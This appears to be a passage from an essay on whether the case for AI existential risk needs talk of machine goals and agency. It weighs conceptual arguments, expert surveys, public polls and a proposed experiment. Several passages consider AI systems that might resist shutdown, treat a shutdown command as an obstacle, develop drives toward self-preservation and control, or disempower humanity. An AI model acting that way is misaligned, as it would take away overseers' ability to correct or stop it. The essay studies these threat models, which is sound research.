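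Looking inside the models could help decide between the two descriptions. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes experiments to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal. If researchers altered such a mechanism in a coding agent and the agent then pursued a different outcome with the same skill across many unfamiliar tasks, it would be hard to deny that a goal partly explained its behaviour. If they could predict the agent equally well from a collection of separate habits, and could change one habit without affecting the others, a description without goals would be better.

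## Whether goal-free arguments are clearer and win wider agreement

People may want to take goals out of the argument for AI risk for different reasons. The new version might be clearer because it contains fewer ambiguous words, or more robust because it depends on fewer disputed premises. It might also persuade more people, though neither clarity nor robustness guarantees that.

These aims can conflict. For example, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 list by the research group AI Impacts, includes a very short goal-free argument that AI will have very large effects on society, and that large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. A reader can accept both premises without taking any view on machine minds. But AI Impacts points out that "large impacts" is vague, since electricity production also has enormous effects and nobody on the project considers it an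 existential risk. The argument was also among the least persuasive in a poll of the public, reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The list's main goal-based argument is that competent AI systems will gain power to achieve goals that conflict with human welfare. A sceptic can dispute more of this argument, but it did better in the poll and includes an account of how the harm would happen.

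### Shifting between two senses of agency

One complaint about the case for AI risk is that its advocates switch between a thin and a thick sense of agency. In the thin sense, an agent has some model of the world and can make and carry out plans. In the thick sense, an agent acts on many kinds of things, including other agents, and uses representations of its goals to adjust its actions as events unfold.

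A car that parks itself is an agent in the thin sense, because it models the space, plans a path and steers along it, but people don't fear it for that reason. The thick sense makes the worry easier to understand, but a sceptic can deny that machines have agency in this sense. Moving from one sense to the other is the same mistake that Christiano objected to with the word "want".

The complaint includes a suggestion to avoid the word "agency" when talking to philosophers, because it raises questions that have little to do with AI safety. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) describes how the standard view differs from the usage of software engineers, who call a system agentic if it pursues tasks autonomously using tools. Some biologists also have trouble with the word. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), the philosopher and theoretical biologist James DiFrisco argues that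 "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about one another, and that it isn't clear how to extend that meaning to all living things.

Sceptics can also assume the thick sense of agency. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks people worry because they confuse recent advances with the enormous task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". Someone whose argument requires neither sentience nor a will can answer Brooks directly. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) doubts that AI systems have genuine agency but still reaches the conclusion in its title.

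Dropping the word "agent" makes an argument clearer only if something more specific replaces it. For example, "this system is an agent, so it may resist shutdown" could become "this system tries another route when a command fails, and it may treat a shutdown command as one more failure". Readers can then see exactly which step to question, but the argument is no more robust, because that step is as uncertain as before.

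Other words in the debate are ambiguous besides "agency". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find that both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for human extinction. That is clearer than Ord's definition, but it leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, which many of the goal-free arguments predict.

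### Redesigning the concept

Researchers could give "agency" a better definition instead of dropping the word. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes conceptual analysis, the study of what people already mean by a word, from conceptual engineering, the search for a meaning that would serve a particular purpose. For example, a philosopher might analyse the everyday concept of chance, while statisticians need a rigorous concept, such as a probability measure, which doesn't have to match everything people say about chance.

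*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies this method to the term "AI safety". It separates the concept people think they are using from the one that determines how they apply a word. For example, many researchers would agree that AI safety covers any harm from AI, but in practice they often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. Something similar may explain the complaint about agency, since an advocate can sincerely define "agent" in the thin sense and still reason with the thick one.

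The philosopher Jeff Sebo offered a possible remedy at a symposium in May 2026, according to Facal's summary. Sebo distinguishes three kinds of agency. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour and some autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them. Sebo proposes asking which capacities matter for the question at hand, instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents. With separate labels, an advocate who has shown only that a system has minimal agency can't assume, without saying so, that it has desires.

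Goals are hard to keep out of a definition of agency. Even Sebo's minimal level includes them. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) adopts a view of agency that requires no mental representations and that, according to the paper, doesn't include goal-directedness. But one of its four conditions for agency is "normativity", which it explains as behaviour guided by specific goals or objectives.

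New terms can also cause confusion. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) use "agentic" for AI systems inspired by agency and "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves, which so far means living things. The distinction is useful, but most readers would probably mix up the two words.

Another speaker at the symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, objected to behavioural definitions altogether. She thinks that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that the more immediate danger is that people will treat them as agents and trust them too much. The AI researcher Tegan Maharaj responded to a different worry, that the two disciplines were talking past each other, and urged researchers to state how they define and measure agency. Maharaj thinks the kinds of agency that matter for safety don't require consciousness.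 The participants never agreed on whether talking about agency helps to communicate the dangers of advanced AI or obscures more immediate ones.

Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, point out that people often redesign a concept to fit a new technology, even if the concept wasn't defective before. "Agency" may have worked well enough for people and animals. If so, a redesign can leave ordinary usage alone and need only specify what the word means when used to predict what an AI system will do.

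### Whether agency is a natural kind

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided, regardless of people's interests. Gold is a standard example. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want. Some writers on AI safety think "agent" is more like "weed". They see it as a convenient summary of many processes, such as maintaining a boundary, modelling oneself and handling information, which different systems combine in different ways.

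This matters because natural kinds support predictions. We can learn the melting point of all gold by measuring one piece, but we can't infer that the next weed is poisonous because one weed is. So if agency is like weediness, we can't infer that a coding agent will protect itself just because animals and people, who are also agents, usually do.

These writers also think that treating agency as a natural kind makes people imagine an ideal agent that maximises a utility function, and expect every real agent to become more like it. The usual argument for this expectation is that anyone whose preferences don't fit a utility function can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers a good career as a writer to a mediocre one, but has no preference between a career in law and either writing career. They might swap the good writing career for law, then law for the mediocre writing career, and end up worse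 off. But they can prevent this by refusing any swap unless they strictly prefer the new career to the one they have. This rule doesn't require them to rank law against writing, so they can avoid exploitation without having a single ranking of everything.

One reply is that utility maximisation belongs to the theory of rationality and isn't essential to agency. Another is that a category belongs in science if it is useful there, and by that standard agency is as legitimate as many categories in biology.

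A reply that helps the risk argument more is that similar pressures produce similar agents. *Three types of constraints in the space of agents* suggests that such pressures make most conceivable agents extremely unlikely and concentrate probability on certain kinds. For example, a company that wants software to run a business will select for planning, persistence and flexibility together. If these capacities usually come together, finding one is evidence of the others, and the term "agent" is useful for prediction whether or not it names a natural kind. Researchers can check this by measuring how often the capacities occur together.

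### What divides the experts

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates between experts, found that disputes about existential risk were mainly about what AI will do, such as whether people can keep it controllable as it develops. This suggests that better definitions alone might not settle them. Definitions mattered much more in a debate about AI companions, where the speakers disagreed about what counts as human connection.

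Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The experts' answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to say that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

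| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

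Safety researchers and academics differed by about half a point on whether AI will have goals, and by more than three times as much on whether people can always switch it off. A goal-free argument would therefore remove one of their smaller disagreements but not a larger one. Some experts already think researchers should be concerned even though they expect tools without goals. They must make up at least 14 percent of the experts, since 77 percent held the first view and 37 percent held the second.

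Field thinks scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Only 21 percent of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Of those, 29 percent expected tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But 21 percent of the sample is about 23 people, so the 29 percent is only six or seven people. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it.

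The survey has other limits. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only about 9 percent of respondents were safety researchers. Field also gave each expert one of four short readings, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None had a clear effect on the experts' opinions.

### Which arguments move the public

AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate. In the main round, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it.

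The arguments that raised estimates most didn't rely on machines having goals. In one, people who gain much more power choose a future that others would find catastrophic. In another, AI speeds up the invention and spread of other dangerous technologies. In a third, events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. Arguments about dangerous new agents raised estimates the next most. But some goal-free arguments raised them less than those did, including the one about large impacts and a competition argument that resembles Critch's, so leaving out goals evidently isn't enough to make an argument persuasive.

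The ranking is also fragile. The 500 people were split among eleven arguments, so only about 45 read each one. A typical argument led about nine of them to raise their estimate and seven to lower it. AI Impacts included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. Presentation also affected the results. In an early round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them.

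An appeal to expert opinion did worst. Online forum readers who voted on the list apparently ranked it last too, since a commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* was surprised by that ranking.

### Whether mentalistic wording changes judged risk

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tested whether wording changes people's views of AI. They rewrote neutral articles about language models and recommendation systems in two versions, one with anthropomorphic language and one without. For example, they wrote in one version that nobody fully understands how these systems "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. People answered questions about AI before and after reading.

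When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control to AI. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. After reading articles warning of catastrophe, a separate group of 97 people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. So a single reading can change opinions, and its content seems to matter more than its wording.

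However, even the articles about catastrophe had no clear effect on fear of losing control, so the questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect a smaller effect of wording. The experiment also didn't test the effect of encountering mentalistic language every day for years. And the neutral articles explained how AI works without arguing that it is dangerous.

An example may persuade people more than any choice of terms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. The researchers then replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, and people in the new groups took the danger much more seriously. However, there was no control group, and the researchers also changed other parts of the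 script. In the first round, people supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so advocates of those rules may not need to win the argument about machine goals.

### An experiment on the argument itself

No study appears to have compared a goal-based and a goal-free version of the same argument. AI Impacts compared arguments with different content, and Hou and colleagues compared different wordings of texts that weren't arguments for risk.

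A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would read a version of Carlsmith's argument that refers to misaligned objectives. The second would read a version with the same length, examples and conclusion that refers instead to systems that steer around human interference. The third would read something irrelevant. Before reading, everyone would say whether they expected AI to have goals of its own. This would identify the sceptics.

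To test clarity, the researchers could ask readers which of several unfamiliar systems the argument covers, and see how often they agree. To test robustness and persuasion, they could ask for the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and of the conclusion. If a sceptic gives three premises a probability of 0.8 and the one about goals 0.3, the conclusion gets 0.8³ × 0.3 ≈ 0.15. If the goal-free premise gets 0.8 and nothing else changes, the conclusion rises to 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. But if the sceptic now doubts that such systems would go as far as disempowering humanity, and lowers that premise to 0.3, the conclusion falls back to 0.15, because the rewriting has only moved the doubt to another premise.

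The goal-free version would succeed if it raised sceptics' estimates of the conclusion's probability more than the goal-based version did, without persuading fewer of the people who already accept that machines have goals. The case for keeping goals would be stronger if sceptics accepted the new premise but rejected a later one, or if other readers found the danger less plausible without goals to explain why a system would seek power. If both versions had the same effect, the word "goal" was probably not the main obstacle.

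The experiment would have to be much larger than AI Impacts' poll. If 20 percent of sceptics raised their estimates after one version and 30 percent did after the other, the experiment would need about 290 sceptics per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If sceptics were as common as in Field's survey, that would mean recruiting nearly 800 people per version.
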